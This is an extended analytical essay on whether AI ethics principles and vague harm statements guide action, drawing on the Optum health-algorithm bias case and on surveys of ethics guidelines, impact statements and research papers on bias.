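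Defenders of principles reply that a principle can be useful without guiding action, because it can help to create the professional culture that AI lacks. "Do no harm" is obvious and too broad to guide a doctor's decisions, yet medical schools keep repeating it because it affects what their students notice. Much of the profession once believed that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change that. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure that a patient understands an operation, while one who doesn't may only collect a signature. Similarly, developers who often discuss inclusion might spot a problem that colleagues who discuss only speed and scale would miss.

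The evidence on codes of ethics gives this reply limited support. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider the ACM's code. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. This is evidence against the idea that reading a code changes behaviour, but the defenders are talking about years of training and social pressure, which no short experiment can reproduce. A more relevant meta-analysis, cited by Mittelstadt, found that a code's mere existence had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. A list of principles therefore doesn't produce such a culture by itself. Neither finding shows that vague wording was to blame, because that would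 require comparing a general code with a more specific one.

Medicine has proven methods for translating ethical principles into practice. Doctors rarely consult high-level principles at the bedside because hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents have already largely turned them into specific guidance. Technology designers also have methods for bringing values into their work, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities. Most of these methods bring ethical questions and affected people into the design process but don't guarantee that the finished product will reflect a given value. They also cost money, and a company under commercial pressure may drop them.

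Morley and her co-authors answer this point by comparing principles to a constitution. A constitution is useful even though it leaves out details such as parking rules, because legislators and courts work out what it requires. The comparison explains how a very general text can have great practical force. But a constitution gets much of that force from courts whose rulings bind everyone, and AI guidelines have no such courts. The independent ethics board in *Ethics as a Service* would do some of the interpreting.

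Taddeo and colleagues point out a gap in the comparison. People can interpret constitutional principles by several methods, and it is unclear which of them suits AI principles, or whether different fields need different ones. They propose a method for high-risk fields and illustrate it with the AI principles of the UK Ministry of Defence. A board that is independent of the institution, and includes representatives of the people affected, divides the life of an AI system into stages, works out what each principle requires at each stage, and sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict. One purpose is to prevent what the paper calls "ethics devolution", in which an institution leaves the interpretation to employees who lack the expertise or resources for it. Both proposals therefore accept Mittelstadt's point about developers who specify principles alone, and try to assign that work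 to others.

**Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose their licence and be sued, but a software engineer expelled by the ACM can keep working, because in most countries the job requires no licence. This contrast has weakened since 2019. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties to users and to the people whose data a system uses. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Monett (2026), in *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, notes that the EU's expert group on AI, which published ethical principles in 2019, also produced materials that were key to the Act. Abstract principles therefore helped bring about enforceable law in Europe, but the Act meets only part of Mittelstadt's test because it does not make developers fiduciaries.

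### Conflicts between principles, and the charge of uselessness

Principles would still conflict in a profession with all four of these advantages, and this is the difficulty that most concerns Whittlestone and colleagues. Making a principle more exact can expose a conflict without resolving it. Their example of such a conflict involves a fairly specific rule from a UK House of Lords committee, under which nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. The rule would forbid a program that diagnoses an illness more accurately than doctors but cannot give a full explanation, and patients might die as a result.

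Some critics call conflicts between principles tensions and recommend looking for them in real cases. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London, the aim of detecting acute kidney injury earlier conflicted with the privacy of patients' records. One of the four tensions these critics consider central is that an algorithm may make predictions more accurate overall while treating some groups unfairly because its developers had no representative data about them.

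Some tensions are strict trade-offs, while others result from the current state of technology or society, and the two kinds need different remedies. More recordings of a particular accent may remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness in speech recognition. But no amount of data will let an imperfect risk score achieve both equal precision and equal error rates for groups that reoffend at different rates. In that case people have to choose, and Whittlestone and colleagues want the public to help make that choice.

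Mittelstadt also expects principles to conflict, so the two papers differ mainly in their recommendations. Whittlestone and colleagues want research on particular tensions to inform standards and regulation. Mittelstadt focuses more on institutions, and suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems and examining the ethics of whole businesses as well as individual engineers.

Munn goes much further and calls AI principles useless. Munn argues that they are meaningless because terms such as "sustainability" cover incompatible aims. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. Mittelstadt thought ambiguity might at best help people fit a principle to its context, but Munn thinks it lets a company define "justice" to match product features it has already chosen. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because the technology industry and computing degrees largely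 ignore ethics, and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

The most serious accusation is that principles are dangerous because they take money and expertise away from better work. Munn would like some of those resources to go into broader questions about power and oppression, and some into narrower technical work. The technical work includes auditing, documenting where datasets come from, and introducing a dataset balanced by gender and skin type to correct a facial analysis system that misclassifies darker-skinned people.

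Those narrow measures are specific responses, but Munn gives no figures for how much money or expertise principles absorb, or for how people would otherwise have used it. The alternatives rely on principles too. In one auditing framework the paper recommends, developers check at every stage how well their work matches their organisation's principles. A team also has to believe that unequal error rates matter before it will spend money on a balanced dataset.

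### What guidance requires

The complaint that a principle is "not action-guiding" can itself be vague. Philosophers who study moral principles and principles of justice have made it more precise by asking what must be true for a person to use a principle to decide what to do. The table applies nine of their conditions to "avoid discrimination", as an engineer responsible for the CV ranker might encounter it. The first five conditions concern the principle, and the other four concern the person applying it.

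| Condition | What it requires | "Avoid discrimination" applied to the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The principle identifies what makes an action right or wrong | The wrong could lie in treating women differently or in shortlisting fewer of them |
| Consistency | Correct use gives the same verdict in identical cases | Two auditors can apply it to the same ranker in good faith and disagree |
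| Determinacy | Each option gets one clear verdict, and there is a way to resolve conflicts | There is no limit on the acceptable gap between men and women, and no ranking of fairness against accuracy |
| Scope | The range of cases is clear, and neither too wide nor too narrow | It may or may not cover social class, or the advertisement that came before the CVs |
| Coherence | Nobody has to do the impossible | If it means both equal precision and equal error rates, the engineer usually cannot comply |
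| Constituency | The person can find out whether the principle applies to them | The vendor and the employer can each think that it applies to the other |
| Comprehension | The person can form the beliefs needed to work out what to do | The engineer may not know which details of a CV reveal an applicant's sex |
| Correctness | Those beliefs are true | The engineer may think that deleting names is enough, when schools and hobbies still reveal it |
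| Ability | The person has the skills and resources to comply | The engineer may have no data on applicants' sex, or no authority to delay a release |

"Avoid discrimination" does badly on the first five conditions, but better drafting could fix most of that. An organisation could name the groups, choose a measure, set a maximum gap and decide in advance what happens when fairness conflicts with accuracy. The resulting rule would cover fewer cases. A rule about the sex of applicants in CV ranking doesn't help someone whose interview software garbles certain accents, so an organisation that wants clear verdicts will need many rules.

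Better drafting helps much less with the last four conditions. Privacy law or company policy may keep the engineer from collecting data on applicants' sex, however exact the rule is. Technical terms can also be misunderstood. Chouldechova uses "predictive parity" for equal precision, but other papers sometimes use it for equal true positive rates, which most researchers call equal opportunity. A team told to test for predictive parity could therefore test the wrong quantity and report success.

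Philosophers distinguish between principles that prescribe an action and principles that only describe an ideal to work towards. "Avoid discrimination" might give a company such an ideal even if critics are right that it prescribes no action. The guidance would be rough, because people who disagree about fairness have different ideals in mind.

A principle can guide action well and still be wrong. "Reject every applicant over 50", for example, is clear, consistent and easy to obey. An exact rule is easier to follow and to criticise than a vague principle, but being exact does not make it a good rule.

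### The debate in 2026

In a 2026 paper, Raphael Max argues that AI ethics should be open to criticism and that a normative concept is useful only if people can tell what would count as meeting or failing it. By that standard, a company that says its hiring software is "fair" has said little until it names a result that would prove the claim wrong. Max also rejects the idea of a "moral free lunch", in which every value can be maximised at once, and wants authors to state their assumptions about feasibility, measurement and institutional incentives. These demands are close to the conditions of determinacy, coherence and ability. The demand about incentives goes beyond those conditions, because an engineer may understand a rule and be able to follow it, yet work for a company that rewards ignoring it.

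Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, disputes the idea that people agree on principles. Downes (2025) asked Google's AI search for the main principles of ethical AI and received nine, beginning with fairness, which it explained as "AI systems should not discriminate against individuals or groups." Downes replied that nobody wants fairness everywhere. Sports award prizes to the fastest and strongest, and schools don't give cannibalism a fair hearing as a way of life. Fairness works as a principle only after somebody decides where it applies, and Downes thinks the privileged make that decision.

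*On ethical AI principles*, the journal version of Downes's argument, concludes that no set of principles represents a consensus on the ethical use of AI in education. In a short note on the paper, Downes (2026) gives three reasons why AI ethics cannot rest on shared principles: they are too vague to apply, they lack unanimous support, and organisations that endorse them drop them when it suits. In a later note, Downes (2026) names the main target as Luciano Floridi, who has written of a global consensus on ethical principles and co-wrote *Ethics as a Service*.

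Only the first of those reasons bears directly on whether principles can guide action. A principle can give clear guidance even if people ignore it or only some of them accept it. Downes sometimes conflates these points, for example by arguing that nobody would use "password123" if security were a universal value. People who choose weak passwords may value security but value convenience more.

In *A matter of principle*, one of two replies the journal published, Dron and George (2026) largely concede that principles aren't universal but deny that this is a problem. They say people use principles as starting points when rules don't cover a case, and to state a dilemma before deciding it. They argue that a principle's meaning depends on the setting. People at a boxing match understand "do not hurt others" differently from kindergarten staff, and neither group is confused. This is a good defence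 where people share an understanding of their practice, as boxers do. Employers, software vendors and job applicants don't share an understanding of fair hiring, and Mittelstadt makes the same point about AI development in general.

Monett, a computer scientist in Berlin, disputes Downes principle by principle. On fairness, Monett objects that Downes defines the idea too narrowly, because unfair results can also come from the data and researchers have several technical approaches to the problem. But Downes was mostly asking who gets to decide what fairness means, rather than making a claim about technology, and having more approaches leaves more to decide. Monett's reply on vagueness is stronger. Principles are addressed to the people who build and use AI systems, and the EU's expert group turned its principles into more concrete requirements, with separate duties for developers and for the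 organisations that deploy their systems. This helps with the problem of constituency, since a vendor and an employer can each see that they have a part to play, but they would still have to decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

### Whether the critique applies to harm statements

Principles are meant to tell people what to do, whereas a harm statement such as "AI systems may be discriminatory" describes a possible problem. Its lack of instructions is therefore not a fault, and the critique of principles has to be applied to harm statements one part at a time.

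The need for consensus can explain vague harm statements only in documents that many parties have to approve. A jointly written guideline may be vague because some parties would not have signed a more specific one. A researcher who finds that a CV ranker marks women down can publish that exact finding without anyone's agreement, so a single author's vagueness must have another cause, such as a lack of evidence or a wish to cover many cases.

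"Discriminatory" is a contested word that usually condemns a system as well as describing it, so what looks like a statement of fact also contains a disputed judgment about fairness. A writer can often avoid this by first describing the event, such as a system ranking women below men with equivalent CVs, and then giving the judgment in a separate sentence.

Readers of a vague harm statement have to fill in the details, just as developers do with principles. But the missing details of a harm are often facts that testing can establish, while deciding how large a gap is acceptable requires a value judgment. Research can therefore improve many harm statements in a way that it cannot improve principles. Mittelstadt calls for case studies of the harms caused by AI systems in commercial use, and notes that companies currently keep most of these systems closed to outsiders.

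To act well, people need both an adequate description of the harm and a norm for responding to it. In the table's terms, an exact description helps with comprehension and correctness, because it gives the engineer true beliefs about what the ranker does, but it adds nothing to determinacy. A company could know that its ranker places women four positions too low on average, have no rule about how large a gap it will tolerate, and refer the matter to an ethics committee. Morley and her co-authors blamed responses like that on vague descriptions of harm, but this company has an exact description and still lacks a norm.

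## How a vague harm turns into a generic response

The gaps in "AI systems may be discriminatory" suggest how vague wording could produce a generic response, which Morley and colleagues did not explain. The sentence doesn't identify a cause, a result that would count as failure, or a person who should act. It also leaves readers to decide what "discriminatory" means.

### When nobody has named the cause

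Suppose a company's directors read the sentence and ask their staff to do something about hiring. The staff don't know whether the problem lies in the CV ranking, the video interviews or the job advertisements. The table shows what some possible measures would do in each case.

| Measure | CV ranking | Video interview | Job advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the ranker to predict something other than the employer's past choices | Can remove the cause | No effect | No effect |
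| Record more speech in the accents that the software garbles | No effect | Can remove the cause | No effect |
| Have the platform show the advertisement equally to all age groups | No effect | No effect | Can remove the cause |
| Give each system more data of the kind it already has | Teaches it the old preference more exactly | Helps only if the new recordings include those accents | Teaches it the old pattern of clicks more exactly |
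| Ethics training | Someone may notice the problem | Someone may notice the problem | Someone may notice the problem |
| A policy against discrimination | Applies, but changes no software | Applies, but changes no software | Applies, but changes no software |
| A review board | May ask for a test | May ask for a test | May ask for a test |

Staff can propose any of the last three measures without knowing which problem they have, so these measures are safe to propose, but they are not always the best choice for applicants. Suppose that only one of the three problems is present and that each is equally likely. A targeted fix chosen at random would solve it one time in three, so on average it would do better than a training course that prevented one case in ten. But the targeted fix would also be plainly irrelevant two times in three, while the training never would be. When a guideline covers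 every industry, there could be hundreds of possible problems. "Algorithmic bias", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, is shorthand for problems at many steps between the first idea for a system and its use. A fix chosen at random from so many would almost always miss, and the training course might then be the better choice.

A wrong guess can also do damage. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates lung cancer risk. Doctors recommend a scan when the risk is above 2%, the point above which the expected benefits outweigh the downsides. In data from a national screening trial, 74% of Black participants were above that threshold, compared with 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants.

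Someone who considers unequal screening rates discriminatory might set separate thresholds so that doctors screen 62% of every group. Black patients would then need a risk above about 2.6% to be screened, and some who would benefit from a scan would not get one. Asian and Hispanic patients with a risk of only 1.2% would get scans with more expected harm than benefit. Equal rates might be sensible for another kind of discrimination, but here they would hurt members of the groups they were supposed to protect. A cautious committee that doesn't know the cause has good reason to avoid such a fix.

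### When no result counts as failure

An employer can show that all its recruiters attended a course. To find out whether the course reduced discrimination, it must also know which applicants were losing out, what they were losing, and how large a loss it would accept. A vague harm statement doesn't specify any of these, so no result can show that the course failed.

Morley and colleagues make a related point about translational tools, which are checklists, methods and software packages meant to turn principles into design steps. These tools set standards for AI systems, but nobody has to test the tools. Companies often treat them as a one-off exercise, which Morley and colleagues warn can create a false sense of security.

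Over time, this could leave an organisation with mostly generic measures, even if it began with a mix of generic and specific ones. If a paired test shows that a change to the CV ranker made no difference, the company has a reason to drop the change, but it never gets a comparable reason to drop the course.

### When nobody is responsible

The vendor of the CV ranker can blame the employer's old hiring records, and the employer can blame the vendor's software. Both can support industry-wide ethics training, because it doesn't require either of them to admit fault or pay for a repair. Translational tools don't necessarily help, because they may not make clear which decision-maker should correct a particular injustice, as Morley and colleagues point out.

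A harm statement that names the employer's records as the cause would make it harder for the employer to avoid the problem. Contracts or laws would still have to settle who should pay, because the vendor also chose to train its software on those records.

### Ethics shopping and ethics washing

People who respond to a vague statement can choose the reading that suits them. This allows ethics shopping (fitting the standard to what an organisation already does) and ethics washing (looking more ethical than one is). Morley and colleagues take both terms from Floridi, their co-author.

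An employer might decide that "discriminatory" means "takes the applicant's sex into account", delete names and titles from CVs, and change nothing else about the system that ranks them. This would be ethics shopping if the employer chose that reading because it required so little change. It would be ethics washing to advertise the result as bias-free hiring, since schools and hobbies can still reveal an applicant's sex. An engineer could make the same choice in good faith, because deleting a column of data is a familiar task.

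But deleting names is specific rather than generic, because it targets one way a harm could come about and anyone can check whether the employer has done it. An employer who is free to choose how to read a vague description of harm can therefore choose a specific response to the wrong problem, which is a different failure from the one Morley and colleagues described.

### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

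The best-documented case of a precise diagnosis comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that helps hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the developer as Optum.

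The researchers had data from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They could see the program's inputs and scores, as well as the patients' later costs and medical records. Outsiders can rarely obtain such data for a commercial product. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

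The program's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label, the quantity its developers trained it to predict, was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, that cost averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

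The scores measured illness much less equally across Black and white patients. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons from earlier work, including poverty, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

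KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* quotes Obermeyer as saying that the algorithm was "letting healthier white patients cut in line ahead of sicker black patients". His description is specific without using any technical terms. It identifies the system, the group, the comparison and the loss. Once someone adds that the algorithm predicts cost, an engineer knows what to change.

The researchers tried that change by training three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. They kept a third of the data out of training and tested the models on it. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

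| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, whom the care programme was meant to find.

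Optum then repeated the researchers' analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Nature also reported that the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the algorithm were unbiased. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. None of the relabelled models raised the share as much.

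### Why removing race would not have helped

Someone who knew only that the program was "racially biased" might have proposed removing race from its inputs, but its developers had already left race out. The disparity was in the costs the program was built to predict, and the other inputs were enough to predict them. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such programs, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) add that including race can even help if the label is right, because it may improve the prediction of what patients need.

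Other changes to the inputs can make a difference. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept future cost as the label and compared a model that used demographic details, current health and past costs with one that used only current health. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients.

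The likely reason is that past costs reflect access to care as well as illness. Of two equally sick patients, the one with higher past costs probably sees doctors more easily and will cost more again next year, without needing more help. The result from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that a useful change to the inputs depends on knowing how the harm comes about. It doesn't show what removing race alone would do, because they removed past costs together with race, sex and age.

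### What happened after the diagnosis

Optum told Nature that it appreciated the work but considered the conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, above all a doctor's judgement. In the 2019 paper's data, doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. If the hospital had chosen among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3% by choosing at random and 26.9% by choosing those with the worst predicted health.

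The researchers hoped to build better labels into a future version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from a trial on existing records, so it measures how the scores changed, not what care patients later received.

Other people could check the diagnosis elsewhere because it was exact. In 2020 Milliman, an actuarial firm, used the paper's definition of bias to test two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of it. A company's favourable report on its own products is weak evidence that they are fair, but an outsider with the data could repeat the test. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presented a method for detecting a biased label and choosing a fairer one, but tried it on only 1,024 patients.

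New York regulators were less exact. In a letter to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, they identified the program's reliance on past spending as the problem, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But they demanded that the company show the program was "not racially discriminatory" or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The quoted demand doesn't specify a test, so the company could have pointed out that Black and white patients with the same score had nearly equal costs. By that measure, the program was fair.

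Generic proposals also continued. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, told Nature that such bias is hard to fix partly because algorithm designers lack diversity and training in the social context of their work. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians may all have known too little to recognise the problem. DHInsights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) uses the same case to introduce the civil rights organisation's plan, which calls for equity audits, community veto power and model cards (documents describing an AI model's uses, limits and risks).

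These proposals are meant to prevent future cases whose causes nobody yet knows, so they don't contradict Morley and colleagues. But they show that people who have an exact description of one harm may still want generic measures to prevent the next one.

### Other explanations for generic responses

A company might choose training and policies because they are cheap, however well someone described the harm to it. They may also be legally safer, since a document that describes exactly how a product harms women could help those women sue. The vague wording could even result from that choice, because a company that has decided to do very little benefits from a description that makes its response look sufficient.

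Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, argue that corporations prefer to talk about risks because the word "harm" would invite accountability, while talking about speculative risks lets them discuss safety in public without committing to concrete changes. The article gives examples of confused terminology but no direct evidence of motive. One example is a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, university researchers with no product to protect, so at least some of the confusion is probably innocent.

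The two kinds of explanation can also work together. CASMI's *AI Safety*, a workshop report from a research centre at Northwestern University, argues that abstractions such as fairness and bias are almost impossible to put into practice, and that technologists use the difficulty of predicting real problems as an excuse for not trying. On this view, vagueness gives an excuse to people who already want to do little.

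Members of Obermeyer's team are more charitable. *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, their Brookings article, reports that most people who make algorithms don't want to spread racial bias but often don't know how to avoid it. That supports the view that poor descriptions are to blame. However, much of the team's experience comes from organisations that asked for its help, which are probably more willing to change than most.

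The hospital case fits either explanation. Optum received an exact description of the harm and helped to test a specific remedy, as Morley and colleagues would expect. But the researchers who described the harm had a study ready to publish, which might also have made a vague reply more embarrassing. The remedy was also easy to implement in software. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the algorithm with another variable is simple, and that the hard part is choosing the variable. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the repair were expensive.

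An experiment could separate the effect of vague descriptions from the effect of incentives. Researchers could give managers at similar companies the same hiring problem and the same budget, describing the harm vaguely to half of them and exactly to the rest. If the managers given the exact description chose more targeted measures, that would suggest the description matters. The researchers could then give everyone the exact description and vary the price of a repair, or the chance that a court would read the company's records. If either change had a large effect on the managers' choices, that would point to incentives. Managers would have to commit real money, because recommending an expensive repair in a questionnaire costs them nothing.

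Researchers would need dated internal documents to find out whether companies choose vague wording on purpose. If engineers had described a harm precisely before the company publicly called it a possible "bias risk", ignorance could not explain the public wording. Ignorance would be a more plausible explanation if the internal documents were just as vague.

### What generic measures can do

People can't design a specific response to a harm until someone has found it. According to Brookings, none of the hospital program's makers, buyers, patients or regulators had noticed its bias. Nature reports that the researchers found it by chance while running routine statistical checks for a study of the care programmes, so a generic habit of checking data led to a specific finding.

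The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* tries to make such discoveries less accidental. It recommends that every organisation list its algorithms, make one senior person responsible for them, give staff a safe way to report concerns, and audit the algorithms regularly. This advice is the same for every algorithm and every harm. It also makes somebody responsible before anyone knows what has gone wrong, although a senior person at a hospital may be unable to change a vendor's program.

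The audits are useful because they are specific. For each algorithm, staff write down what it should predict and what it actually predicts, then look for groups the difference could hurt. Obermeyer and colleagues used this approach at an emergency department whose triage score depended partly on the resources a patient was likely to use. Doctors and nurses listed the urgent conditions they would not want to miss, and the team found that the score caught these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients. The team could have missed this if it had checked only whether the score predicted resource use.

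Lessons from one specific harm can also improve generic measures. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses the hospital case as an example and includes a check, for any medical model, of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital can use this check even when nobody suspects a problem with the model.

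Generic measures also make sense when a harm has many causes. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, analysed the views of 42 respondents on health care algorithms. The responses suggested that bias can enter at every stage of development and use, whether or not an algorithm includes race. If ten causes each contribute a little, repairing one may make no visible difference, and regularly checking the results for each group may be more useful.

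Some problems appear only after a system has been in use for years. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, the oncologist Ravi Parikh discussed a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. Its precision fell by 4% between 2016 and 2021, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives among more than five million veterans. Parikh recommends monitoring the score continuously and planning in advance how to recalibrate it. Monitoring can detect such a decline before anyone knows the cause, as long as the health service has already decided what counts as a correct prediction.

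## How guidelines, papers and model cards describe harms and remedies

The first step in Morley and colleagues' claim is that documents describe the harms of AI vaguely. This step is the easiest to check, because researchers can read the documents and count the vague descriptions. Several teams have done this for ethics guidelines, research papers and model cards, although each used its own test of vagueness. Most of them studied only the wording, not what readers did next, so their counts show how common vague descriptions are but seldom what effects they have.

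### Ethics guidelines

In the 84 AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues sorted into principles, harm mainly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Less often it meant loss of trust or skills, or damage to infrastructure, emotions or finances. Some documents named particular dangers, such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, while others stated only that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm.

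To prevent harm, the documents proposed data quality checks, privacy protection built into the design, industry standards, legal compliance, tests, monitoring and audits. For justice and fairness, they proposed technical standards, information about people's rights, more testing and auditing, rights to appeal and redress, and a more diverse workforce. Most of these measures are generic, because they would suit a bodily injury as well as a case of discrimination. Some guidelines more specifically recommended accurate, complete and diverse training data. That could help the applicants whose accented speech the interview software garbles, but probably not the people over 50 who never see the job advertisement.

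This is limited evidence of vagueness, because the survey coded themes and did not score how exactly each document described a harm. Any summary of 84 documents in a few pages will also sound more general than the documents do. Some of the survey's other findings are stronger evidence. Thirteen guidelines did not specify whom they addressed, and 27 addressed several groups at once. The guidelines rarely defined responsibility and variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. Jobin and colleagues concluded that several principles remained undefined or "disconnected from the requirements necessary for their realization".

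The measures also varied with the type of organisation that wrote the guideline. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits to make AI more transparent, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also wrote about fairness and unwanted bias much more than about discrimination. Vague descriptions of harm may leave room for these differences, but organisations' interests or expertise could produce them even if every guideline described the harm exactly.

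### Impact statements by AI researchers

A guideline has to cover many systems, so it has to be somewhat general. A researcher describing the effects of one new method should find it easier to be exact. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad consequences for society.

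*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) coded statements from a set of 1,899 papers in random order and stopped after 300, when new ones added little. Bias came up in 72 of them (24%), but few authors explained what they meant by a biased dataset. One paper about removing noise from images warned that if the method failed, it could cause "biases or failures" in later tasks. A reader cannot tell who would be harmed, or whether "biases" means unfairness to people or only statistical error.

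A paper on genetics was much more exact, explaining that most of the studies behind polygenic scores, which estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait, recruited people of European ancestry. The scores are therefore more accurate for those people and could widen health gaps between groups. This description identifies the system, the groups, the comparison and most of how the harm occurs. It also suggests a remedy, which is to recruit more people of other ancestries.

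Nearly two thirds of the statements (193) mentioned who the work might affect, including people who would benefit. Some named a whole field, such as healthcare, and others named a particular group, such as people with aphasia, a language disorder. Only 31 statements mentioned when the effects might occur, and they seldom did more than distinguish immediate from long-term effects.

Recommendations were less common than warnings. Nineteen statements made recommendations about fairness. Some only urged people to pay attention to it, while others called for more varied data or tasks. Across all topics, 72 statements indicated who might be responsible for acting, and 22 made recommendations without assigning them to anyone.

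Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the full set, which was down to 1,898 after the conference removed one paper from its website. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest had 4,337 words and came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. These figures measure effort and tone, and even a long statement can be vague.

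In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, in which they asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. They also gave guidance on what to consider, but an author who had written only "AI systems may be discriminatory" could truthfully have answered yes.

### What researchers mean by "bias"

Researchers who wrote impact statements were often covering a subject outside their own research. Those who specialise in bias might be expected to describe it better. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. It classified each paper's stated motivation and its technique for measuring or reducing bias, using the same categories for both. The table gives the number of papers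 in each category. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Category | Motivation | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harms, such as unfair access to jobs or credit | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

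Twenty-three papers, 16% of the total, gave vague motivations or none. One stated only that a language system should not discriminate against anyone based on demographic attributes. Even papers with clearer motivations often did not explain what was harmful, to whom and why.

"Racial bias" had at least three meanings. Some papers used it for systems that associated names common among African Americans with unpleasant words. Others used it for emotion-detection software that gave different scores to sentences that differed only in such names. A third group used it for programs that rated posts as more offensive when the author wrote in African-American English. The first two problems concern text about Black people and the third concerns text by them, and a company could fix one problem without fixing the others.

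The technique column has no vague entries, although Morley and colleagues would expect vague motivations to lead to generic responses. Researchers who had barely explained the harm still proposed a definite measurement or a change to the software. The usual problem was that the technique poorly matched the stated harm. Thirty papers cited allocative harms, but only four tried to measure or reduce them. Papers on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers for other programs to use, often mentioned the risk that a CV filter built on them would treat people unfairly. Many of the papers that cited such later effects never measured them.

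Blodgett and colleagues find it unsurprising that papers with vague motivations use techniques that draw little on research outside the field. But vagueness cannot fully explain the gap in the first row, because those papers had at least named the kind of harm. Convenience may explain some of it, since anyone can download word embeddings but few researchers can obtain an employer's hiring records. The totals also don't show whether the 23 vague papers chose worse-matched techniques than the others, so they can't be used to test the claim.

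### Whether AI ethics papers name the people harmed

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined the field that the complaint about vagueness comes from. They annotated 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at its two leading conferences, FAccT and AIES, reading each paper's abstract, introduction, and conclusion or discussion. Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers and agreed on nearly all of them.

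About half of the papers (52%) were concrete, meaning they dealt with an existing technology, a particular group of people or a particular social setting. The share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. The other papers discussed ideas such as fairness and harm in the abstract, often through thought experiments or mathematics.

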